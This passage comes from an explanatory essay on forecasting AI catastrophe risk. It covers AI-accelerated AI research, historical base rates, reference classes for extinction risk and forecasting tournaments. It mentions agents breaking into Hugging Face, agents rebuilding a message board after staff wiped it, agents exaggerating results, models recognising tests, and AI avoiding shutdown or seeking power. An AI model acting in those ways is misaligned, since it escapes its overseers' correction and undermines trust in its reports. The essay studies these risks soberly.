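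Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers were known sceptics about rapid self-improvement, though they recruited colleagues who disagreed. Epoch AI's test is less open to these doubts because it compared scores, but it covers only one discovery. Neither study shows how long the limits will last.

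Agents do better when success is measured numerically. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports on PostTrainBench, in which agents improve other language models through post-training. Scores rose from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 in about six months. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that sped up a piece of chip-level code by more than 15 per cent over the best human version. The experts who set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best people but better executed. The same article contrasts such gains with Muon, a training technique from original human research that cut the time to train a small language model in a public contest from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

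Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. How far that gap limits self-improvement depends on how much progress people can make with checkable tasks alone.

### Faster research with people still involved

Agents can speed up AI research without working alone. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its researchers were using coding agents more but also had more compute, so the record can't show how much the agents contributed.

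METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined unpublished data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

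Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On the main public measure, which combines benchmark scores, the speed-up is 1.9 times for Anthropic's models but 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Suppose larger training runs and better algorithms had been contributing equally to progress. To double the overall rate of progress while training runs grow at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, and compute for experiments does not grow faster, labour must rise ninefold (three squared). After allowing for a range of assumptions and for ideas that have become harder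 to find, Cotra puts the increase in labour at roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Self-reports of this kind can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower, although AI tools were far weaker then. A twelvefold gain would also mean the work people still do themselves takes at most a twelfth of the time the whole job used to take.

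Tadepalli thinks a company whose researchers had become so productive would also give them more compute for experiments. Under the formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, tripling the rate of software progress would take more than seven times as much labour if experimental compute grew only as before, but three times as much if compute rose in proportion to labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is then below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but compute for experiments is separate. If Tadepalli is right, self-improvement still depends heavily on chips, which are expensive, slow to make and easier for a regulator to count than ideas.

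Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Much of AI's improvement has therefore come from better algorithms, which don't have to wait for new factories. However, people were making that progress before agents could help much, so Kaplan's account does not establish how much of it AI now produces. Kaplan also still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

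The laboratory evidence and the tests of agents working alone are compatible. METR found that AI alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. AI does a growing share of the work while people supply much of the judgement, which is still closer to Moore's law than to Good's machine. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

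### Applying base rates to a changing technology

An insurer can use last year's mortality table because people this year are much like people last year. Self-improvement weakens the corresponding assumption for AI, that the next model will be much like earlier ones. Suppose developers release one model per doubling of efficiency, and a model's record becomes half as relevant with each new release. The records then have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which never add up to more than 2, so any number of trouble-free models provides no more evidence than two fully relevant ones. Laplace's rule would never put the chance of a catastrophe with the next model below one in four. Partial pooling would therefore still rely mostly on the record of other technologies, even after many models.

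Assessments also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July. It agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it made about as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in seven months.

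The time available for correction shrinks in the same way. Suppose researchers find a fault at the start of the fifth doubling and take six months to understand and repair it. If *r* = ½, the fifth doubling lasts 16 years, so the system will have barely changed by the time they finish. If *r* = 2, efficiency will have risen about sixfold by then, and the repair may no longer suit the system.

AI could also speed up repairs, by searching code for faults or running safety experiments. If it sped up every part of correction as much as it sped up development, correction would keep pace. But the Montreal Protocol also required governments to agree and companies to change what they made, and faster chemistry research would not have achieved either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much AI research AI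 itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such figures continually, which would shorten the delay before anyone noticed a problem, though someone would still have to decide to stop.

Mistakes can also pass from one generation to the next. A lathe with a faulty guiding screw cuts the same fault into the screws it makes. Maudslay checked his workshop's products with a separate measuring instrument. An agent that exaggerates its experimental results could likewise lead developers to build a bad method into the next model, unless they check its work independently. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

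## Forecasts of AI risk built from historical comparisons

AI agents have a short record and keep changing, so estimates of the risk of disaster have to rely mostly on other cases. In 2023 a machine-learning researcher estimated the risk by counting the great catastrophes of the past five centuries, and an economist compared AI with half a dozen classes of past cases. A forecasting tournament in 2022 asked 169 people to predict and debate the same risk. The estimates differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from choices about what to count and how to average.

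### Catastrophes since 1500

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started from disasters of every kind, not only technological ones. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and calculated the share of the world's population each event killed. Since 1500, eleven events have killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Events that kill at least 10 per cent are about a tenth as frequent, at 0.2 per cent a year, which implies about a 5 per cent chance of one in the next 25 years.

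Both rates lie on a simple curve. If *r* is the share of humanity that an event kills, events at least that deadly happen about

0.0002 / *r*

times a year. The curve breaks down at both ends. For events that kill 0.1 per cent, it predicts one every five years, but the lists contain only one about every twelve, perhaps because many smaller disasters went unrecorded. For events that kill everyone (*r* = 1), it predicts one every 5,000 years, although our species has survived for roughly 300,000. So the curve is no use for estimating extinction.

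Even the 10 per cent figure has little data behind it. At 0.2 per cent a year, the whole period since 1500 should contain about one such event. If it did contain exactly one, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the 25-year risk would run from about 0.1 to 23 per cent. The counting is also rough. Steinhardt's data include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China twice, as a war and as a famine.

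It is also unclear whether catastrophes should be counted per year or per doubling of the world economy. The economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before, so a constant rate per doubling would make catastrophes much more frequent now. Steinhardt saw no sign of this, and big catastrophes have been rarer since the 1950s. The decline is partly due to better food production, which will probably last, and partly to a long peace among the great powers, which may end.

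None of the deadliest events on the lists was a technological accident. Steinhardt inferred that being a new technology does little to make AI dangerous, since none of the many technologies people have introduced has killed 1 per cent of humanity. He looked instead at what the worst killers had in common, and included the causes of other species' extinctions, such as those of the large mammals that died out as humans spread. Something that kills on a global scale either starts out at that scale, as a change in climate does, or has a way of reaching it. Pathogens reach it by copying themselves, and armies and states by coordinating large numbers of people.

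AI shares several of these properties. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, developers can train AI systems to coordinate, and such systems might seek power. Steinhardt acknowledged that AI research could also help prevent famines and slow climate change, but many technologies have offered such benefits, and almost none could replicate, adapt and coordinate. He therefore expected AI to raise the 25-year risk of an event that kills a tenth of humanity from 5 to 15 per cent.

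This is a better use of history than counting harmless inventions, because it addresses why things went badly, which is needed to meet Hesse's causal requirement. But the 10 points are Steinhardt's judgement and do not follow from the count. They imply that AI alone would cause disasters of this size about twice as often as all causes together have since 1500.

A forecaster also needs to know how often self-replicating things cause catastrophes, but the search for common properties only shows how many catastrophes involved self-replication. Steinhardt's full list, which goes back before 1500, has 17 events that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity, and four of them were epidemics. If 400 new diseases had begun to spread among people over the same period, only one in a hundred would have killed that many. Most armies have never come close to doing so either. Barnett's demand that people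 search for all the relevant cases applies here as well as to chimpanzees and lion cubs.

### Six reference classes and two kinds of average

Steinhardt left open how often a more intelligent species wipes out less intelligent ones. The economist Freitas-Groff tried to estimate this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, along with base rates from five other reference classes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. The estimates below cover the first fifty years of superhuman AGI.

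| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous technologies that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| New species with superior abilities | Share of other species they drive to extinction | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
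| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources they control | 20% | 29% |

The sixth class is past accidents involving AI systems. Freitas-Groff considers it almost useless for estimating extinction risk, because so few of those accidents have killed anyone. The published geometric mean for this class is also higher than the highest estimate in it, which must be an error.

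The arithmetic mean of n estimates is their sum divided by n, and the geometric mean is the nth root of their product. Freitas-Groff takes the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference when probabilities are small. For two estimates of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 per cent and the geometric mean is about 0.1 per cent. Across all the extinction classes, the weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.032 per cent, so the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred.

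The right average depends on why the estimates differ. If a forecaster thinks one of two classes is the correct guide but has no idea which, the arithmetic mean is correct, because a one-in-two chance of a 10 per cent risk adds 5 percentage points to the overall risk. The geometric mean makes more sense if both estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity. The reference-class problem seems closer to the first situation, because the classes are rival descriptions of AI. But the arithmetic mean then depends almost entirely on the highest estimate and its weight, which the forecaster has to set by judgement.

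The choice of reference class matters even more. Using arithmetic means, the estimated danger from AI is over a thousand times higher if AI resembles a new species than if it resembles the known extinction threats. Freitas-Groff suspects that the figure for known threats is too low for AI, because an asteroid or a disease would have to kill everyone by accident, while a system with goals might do so deliberately. Goal-directedness is therefore the main reason to exclude known threats from the comparison, which raises the estimate.

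The answer also varies within a class, depending on which species are included. Half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The rate falls from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent when averaged over the great apes, and to 0.1 per cent over some 450 species of primate. The relevant figure depends on whether superhuman AI would be more like a human or a typical primate, and counting extinctions can't settle that.

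The species figures also need to be adjusted for time, because humans took tens of thousands of years to cause those extinctions. Freitas-Groff handles much of the dispute over how fast AI could change the world by giving equal weight to two assumptions. One is that AI would move no faster than a biological species, in which case fifty years is too short for it to do much. The other is that its speed depends on the number of computations it performs, in which case it would have time to do all the damage that humans did.

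For consumer products, estimates range from 58.5 per cent, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, to roughly one in five billion, the chance of dying from recalled meat. About a third of new drugs had a safety problem after approval, but companies withdrew only about 1 per cent for safety reasons. A reference class like this can support almost any forecast unless the forecaster first decides how serious a defect must be to count.

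### The risk after *n* harmless technologies

Past technologies seem to be the most natural class for AI. None has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff had to estimate a probability from a record with no events. The calculation uses the general form of Laplace's rule, (*k* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*), with a starting distribution in which *a* and *b* are both ½, a common way to represent ignorance. After *n* harmless technologies and no extinctions (*k* = 0), the estimated risk from the next technology is

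0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Freitas-Groff searched a list of historic inventions for those that might have seemed capable of ending the world. There are about ten if they are grouped into broad categories and about eighty if they are counted separately. The formula gives 0.5/11, or 4.5 per cent, for *n* = 10 and 0.5/81, or 0.6 per cent, for *n* = 80. As with Laplace's own version, dividing the same history more finely lowers the estimate.

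The result also depends heavily on the starting distribution. When no events have occurred, the numerator of the formula is just *a*, so halving *a* while keeping *a* + *b* fixed halves the estimated risk, however long the record is.

| Starting distribution | Risk before any cases | After 10 harmless technologies | After 80 harmless technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 (Laplace) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
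| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 (Freitas-Groff) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.62% |
| *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.99 | 1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Few people would have given the first threatening invention a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating estimates that start from that assumption as something like an upper bound. They leave out evidence such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

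Another calculation avoids the starting distribution by asking which risks the record makes implausible. If each technology had carried a risk θ, ten harmless ones in a row would have less than a 1 per cent chance of happening whenever θ exceeded

1 − 0.01^(1/10),

or about 37 per cent. For eighty technologies the limit is about 5.6 per cent. So even if AI is exchangeable with earlier technologies, ten safe ones rule out only very large risks. Any forecast far below that limit owes more to other knowledge, or to the starting assumption, than to the record.

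Freitas-Groff concludes that sensible ways of combining the reference classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. Single-digit percentages are easy to reach, but a chance above one half requires treating the arrival of humans as the only relevant precedent.

The same exercise gives much higher figures for how much AI will control. Freitas-Groff averages over governments and corporations, new species, earlier inventions and trends in automation, and estimates that AI would control 16 to 26 per cent of the resources now available to people. Inventions have transformed the world several times without destroying humanity, so there are past transformations to count. Control of resources need not be harmful, because people might still direct the AI. But the historical comparisons support worries about a gradual loss of influence, such as those of Kulveit and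 colleagues, more than they support a forecast of sudden extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A single forecaster's choices might be eccentric, so one remedy is to ask many people and make them defend their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were experts, including about thirty on AI, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events months or a few years ahead. They first made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them.

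The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organisers can calculate these scores within days. The idea is that if participants can't coordinate, their best guess about what other careful people will conclude is their own careful conclusion. But people who share a mistaken view can still score well by predicting one another.

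Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these median estimates:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

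The superforecasters estimated about a 9 per cent chance that a tenth of humanity would be killed, from any cause, by 2100. Steinhardt's historical rate gives about 14 per cent over the same period, though it also includes disasters that take up to ten years. The superforecasters thus expected the rest of the century to be somewhat safer than the past five centuries, even with AI.

The teams used historical frequencies where they had them. For pandemics, they usually put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1 per cent of humanity at between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent a year, though they disagreed about how far back to look. They had no past events to count for AI. One team argued that killing nearly everyone would be so hard to organise that it was very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Others listed the people an AI would have to hunt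 down, including two million in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Sceptics also cited a different base rate, the poor record of past predictions that AGI was near.

Those who were more worried replied that recent progress had been faster than expected, and that AI might improve itself, invent weapons nobody has thought of, or act to avoid being switched off. These claims are about how AI differs from earlier threats, so a low base rate does not rebut them.

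Even the sceptical superforecasters did not simply apply the severity of past disasters to AI. They gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4 per cent chance, almost twice the chance they gave an AI catastrophe, but put extinction from nuclear war at only 0.074 per cent. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the one for catastrophe implies that about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six.

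Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of debate, although the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, which is easier when no result could prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

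Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among superforecasters in the top fifth and 0.24 per cent among the five AI experts in the top fifth. Better judges may be less worried, but the scores may also reflect how well superforecasters know each other's views. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

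### The 2025 check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Four questions concerned tests of AI ability: MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects; QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

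| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts would have. But all four resulted from the same advances in language models. Counting them as a single result and using the averages reduces the factor to about 2.5, which is modest evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better.

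Forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture was about thirty times too high. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that kept changing slowly. A rule of "no change" will usually do well on such questions, but it can't predict a break with the past. Its success therefore supports using base rates for most questions, but only weakly supports trusting them about AI.

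### Why being wrong about capability does not settle the risk

The chance that AI causes extinction depends both on how likely AI is to become powerful and on how likely powerful AI is to kill everyone. The test results bear directly only on the first, so although the superforecasters underestimated AI, they did not necessarily underestimate its dangers.

A survey after the tournament helps estimate how much of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts comes from different views on whether AGI will arrive. The superforecasters who took part had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they gave a median estimate of 1 per cent for human extinction. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. With that assumption, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared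 with about nine times before. The groups were small, especially the experts, and the two surveys worded the question slightly differently.

In a follow-up in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, work for eight weeks with eleven AI experts who were concerned about it. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. Yet the sceptics ended with a 0.12 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, while the concerned group ended with 20 per cent.

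The sceptics took their base rate from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group took theirs from more intelligent species displacing less intelligent ones. Each group could explain the other's argument, so misunderstanding does not account for much of their disagreement. A better estimate of either base rate would not have settled which reference class to start from.

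The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If the belief that "the world changes slowly" led the sceptics to underestimate both AI's progress and its dangers, the test results count somewhat against their risk forecasts. But the evidence for this is weak, because people's accuracy on the 38 questions in the tournament had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was.

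The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without help. Even that answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of real-world demonstration the sceptics wanted, because it involved unauthorised hacking and cooperation. However, the agents did not fight off attempts to stop them or copy themselves to other computers to survive.

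### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026, reports that experts and superforecasters have nearly converged on capability. Both groups give an 80 per cent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI existed, and experts gave 9 per cent.

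The same survey asked panellists to rank AI against past technologies on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, which is level 8. They gave 24 per cent to level 9, alongside agriculture, and 11 per cent to level 10, which Silver reserves for changes on the scale of the rise of humans. Among people who had answered the question nine months earlier, superforecasters had moved up by 0.39 of a level and experts by 0.20. Electricity remained the most popular comparison, but the experts gave a combined 35 per cent to levels 9 and 10, where there are far fewer past cases and a base rate is hardest to estimate.

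Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel in May and June 2026 to forecast harm under two levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI would still be only a capable assistant, and the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that by 2100 it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In the rapid scenario, AI would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, and the median estimate was 10 per cent. Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, so the main concern is whether people can correct problems in time. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe on that scale.

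Estimates for mid-century can be compared because they all concern AI killing about a tenth of humanity or more.

| Forecasters | Period | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2023 | Next 25 years | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | By 2050 | 0.73% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | By 2050 | 5% |
| Panel experts, slow progress, 2026 | By 2050 | 1% |
| Panel experts, rapid progress, 2026 | By 2050 | 5% |

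The 2026 panel was no more worried about rapid progress than the tournament's experts had been about AI in general four years earlier, even though AI had advanced unexpectedly fast in between. The two groups were different and answered different questions, so the comparison can't establish that expert opinion stayed the same.

Experts and superforecasters are no longer divided over smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Many past technologies have caused accidents of that size, so a forecaster can predict one without assuming that AI is different. The groups' forecasts diverge only for much deadlier events, which have few or no historical precedents.

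The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe also explains why some headlines sound much worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk.

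IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A tenth of humanity is about 800 times the threshold for deaths. The financial threshold is even lower. If AI progresses rapidly, the institute's panel gives a one-in-four chance that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will reach $93 billion in 2031, so one year of cybercrime could come close to qualifying as a catastrophe.

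All of these forecasts date from before July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face. Forecasters who revise them will have to decide how much a few months of evidence about agents should change estimates based mainly on species, wars and earlier inventions.

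## What the cases share, where they differ and how much weight the record deserves

A forecaster who uses history must decide which past cases resemble AI agents, and how far to trust those cases once the agents have their own record. CFCs, electricity, rabbits and the East India Company differ in ways that affect both decisions.

| Case | Pursues goals? | Copies itself? | Adapts to control? | Serves many purposes? | Depends on people? | How people corrected it |
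|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | No | No | No | A few | Yes, to make them | A treaty ended production and firms found substitutes |
| Electricity | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, to generate and install it | Safety codes, and later coordination of the grid |
| Morris worm (1988) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, for running computers | Researchers circulated repairs within days |
| Rabbits in Australia | Only food and safety | Yes | Yes, by evolving | No | No | Fences failed; each virus works for a while |
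| Humans, as other animals met them | Yes | Yes | Yes, by learning | Yes | They are people | The animals had no means of correction |
| East India Company | Yes, profit | No | Yes, by bribery and secrecy | Trade, tax and war | Yes, for every task | Parliament took over in stages, from 1773 to 1858 |
| AI agents in 2026 | Yes, mostly assigned ones | People copy them, very cheaply | Yes, within a task and through training | Yes | Yes, for chips and power, but less and less for the work | Developers repair, retrain or switch off the copies they control |

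AI agents combine features that most of the earlier cases had separately. They have as many uses as electricity, find ways round rules as the Company did, and are about as easy to copy as the worm. Only humans had all of these features before, and many of the animal species that met them died out. The remaining difference in the table between AI agents and humans is that the agents depend on people.

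People made lasting repairs when the thing they were trying to control could not adapt, but their repairs were slow or kept wearing off when it could. The cases were chosen because they differ from one another, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. CFCs could not adapt, but they also had few makers and good substitutes, and either of those might explain the treaty's success equally well.

### Which class fits which question

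No single class fits AI agents for every purpose, so it makes sense to choose one for each question.

| Question about AI agents | Most useful comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will organisations use them widely? | Recent general-purpose technologies, such as the internet | Few cases, and hospitals differ greatly from software firms |
| How many surprises will they bring? | Electricity and other general-purpose technologies | The class is small and its boundaries are vague |
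| Can people recall a model that anyone can download? | Introduced species and computer worms | A stored copy does nothing until somebody runs it |
| Will agents keep to their rules? | Institutions, together with tests of agents | Human staff are not copies of one another, and models may recognise a test |
| Could AI end human control? | None with a usable base rate | The spread of humans is a single case |

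The best reference class for a model can change suddenly. A model resembles livestock while only its developer runs it, but becomes more like a rabbit once the developer publishes it or someone steals it.

An answer to one of these questions may have little bearing on another. Even if hospitals take decades to adopt AI, the agents already at work in software firms may not obey their instructions. Similarly, a test in which an agent breaks its rules is not evidence that businesses will adopt agents quickly.

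### Whether "technology" is a class at all

Elmore (2023) argues in *The "technology" bucket error* that technology is too broad a class to forecast from. Ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses have so little in common that their average outcome is a poor guide to any new technology. Elmore also notes that people who celebrate technology's record tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without obviously holding the world back.

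Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, would still use reference classes, but much narrower ones, such as other machine-learning models when predicting what a new model can do. In Elmore's view, calling AI a "weapon" or an "alien mind" would be as accurate as calling it a technology and would lead to different forecasts.

Matthew Barnett agreed with most of this but defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb that sufficient evidence can override. Barnett compared it with the rule that lying is bad. Most people accept exceptions to that rule but demand a strong reason for each, especially when they can't foresee all the consequences. Barnett had seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives would make AI catastrophic, so he saw no reason to treat AI as an exception.

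Julian Hazell, another commenter, replied that a person can accept the rule and still find the risk unacceptable. If AI had a 90 per cent chance of going wonderfully and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would fit the pattern of technology usually being good, but the stakes and the difficulty of reversing course would be enough to override the rule. Barnett agreed that the risk was too high and supported regulation, so the two disagreed less about policy than about what counts as an exception.

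The rule concerns the most likely outcome, whereas a decision also depends on how bad the unlikely outcomes are. If success is worth one unit and catastrophe costs *L* units, a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is worth taking only if

0.9 > 0.1 × *L*,

which means only if the catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as success is good. Few people would say that of extinction. A long run of beneficial technologies supports the 90 per cent but has no bearing on *L*.

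Wide classes also have a statistical advantage, because more cases give a steadier estimate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 per cent of technologies cause some kind of serious harm. A forecaster who counts 1,000 of them will usually get within a percentage point or two of that figure, while one who counts only the ten closest relatives of AI could easily be off by 10 points. On average, those ten cases would give a better estimate of the rate among AI's close relatives than the wide class does only if that rate were above about 23 per cent or below about 4 per cent. Elmore is therefore right that a wide class can mislead, but a narrow class has to be very different from it before its few cases give the better estimate.

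### Whether anything could refute "AI is different"

Narrowing the class to superintelligence leaves no past cases at all. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that arguments for catastrophic risk often rely on doing this. AgentMa calls the exception "self-sealing", meaning that no observation could count against it, and describes three moves that protect it:

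- A speaker can declare that the real subject is superintelligence, which lies outside any sample.
- Whenever someone points out an obstacle, the speaker can reply that enough intelligence would get round it.
- The speaker can describe the future system so loosely that it differs from any past case in whatever way the argument needs.

AgentMa thinks this explains how people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

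The criticism is fair when people say only that a future system can overcome every obstacle. It is much weaker when they propose a difference that researchers can look for, and researchers have already found evidence on both sides. Agents at OpenAI re-established a message board after staff unknowingly wiped the old one, which suggests that some kinds of correction don't last. But changing the agents' instructions and software could cut their rate of attack more than a hundredfold, which counts against a fixed drive to break out. In Epoch AI's test, agents fell far short of a human discovery, which counts against the idea that AI research could already do without people.

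*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is partly open to this criticism. The group expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop that will make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant, which sounds like AgentMa's second move. But it also expects the loop to begin within 2 to 10 years, so the forecast will have failed if no loop has begun by then. In the meantime, measurements such as METR's can show whether AI research is speeding up.

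Optimists can also protect their view from evidence. If they treat every accident as a teething problem and every year without a catastrophe as confirmation, only a catastrophe could change their minds.

AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives, and concludes that nobody should trust predictions from abstract reasoning about an unprecedented system. The disagreement is a good reason for modesty, but it also weakens the case for base rates. We can't tell whether a good record will carry over to AI without knowing why past technologies went well, and historians disagree about that too.

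AgentMa also takes a warning from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that Russian revolutionaries argued for years about categories such as "the working class" and "the people". None of them anticipated what now seems to matter more for economic development, such as voluntary exchange and knowledge spread among many people. Goal-directedness, generality and the other proposed disanalogies could prove equally poor categories.

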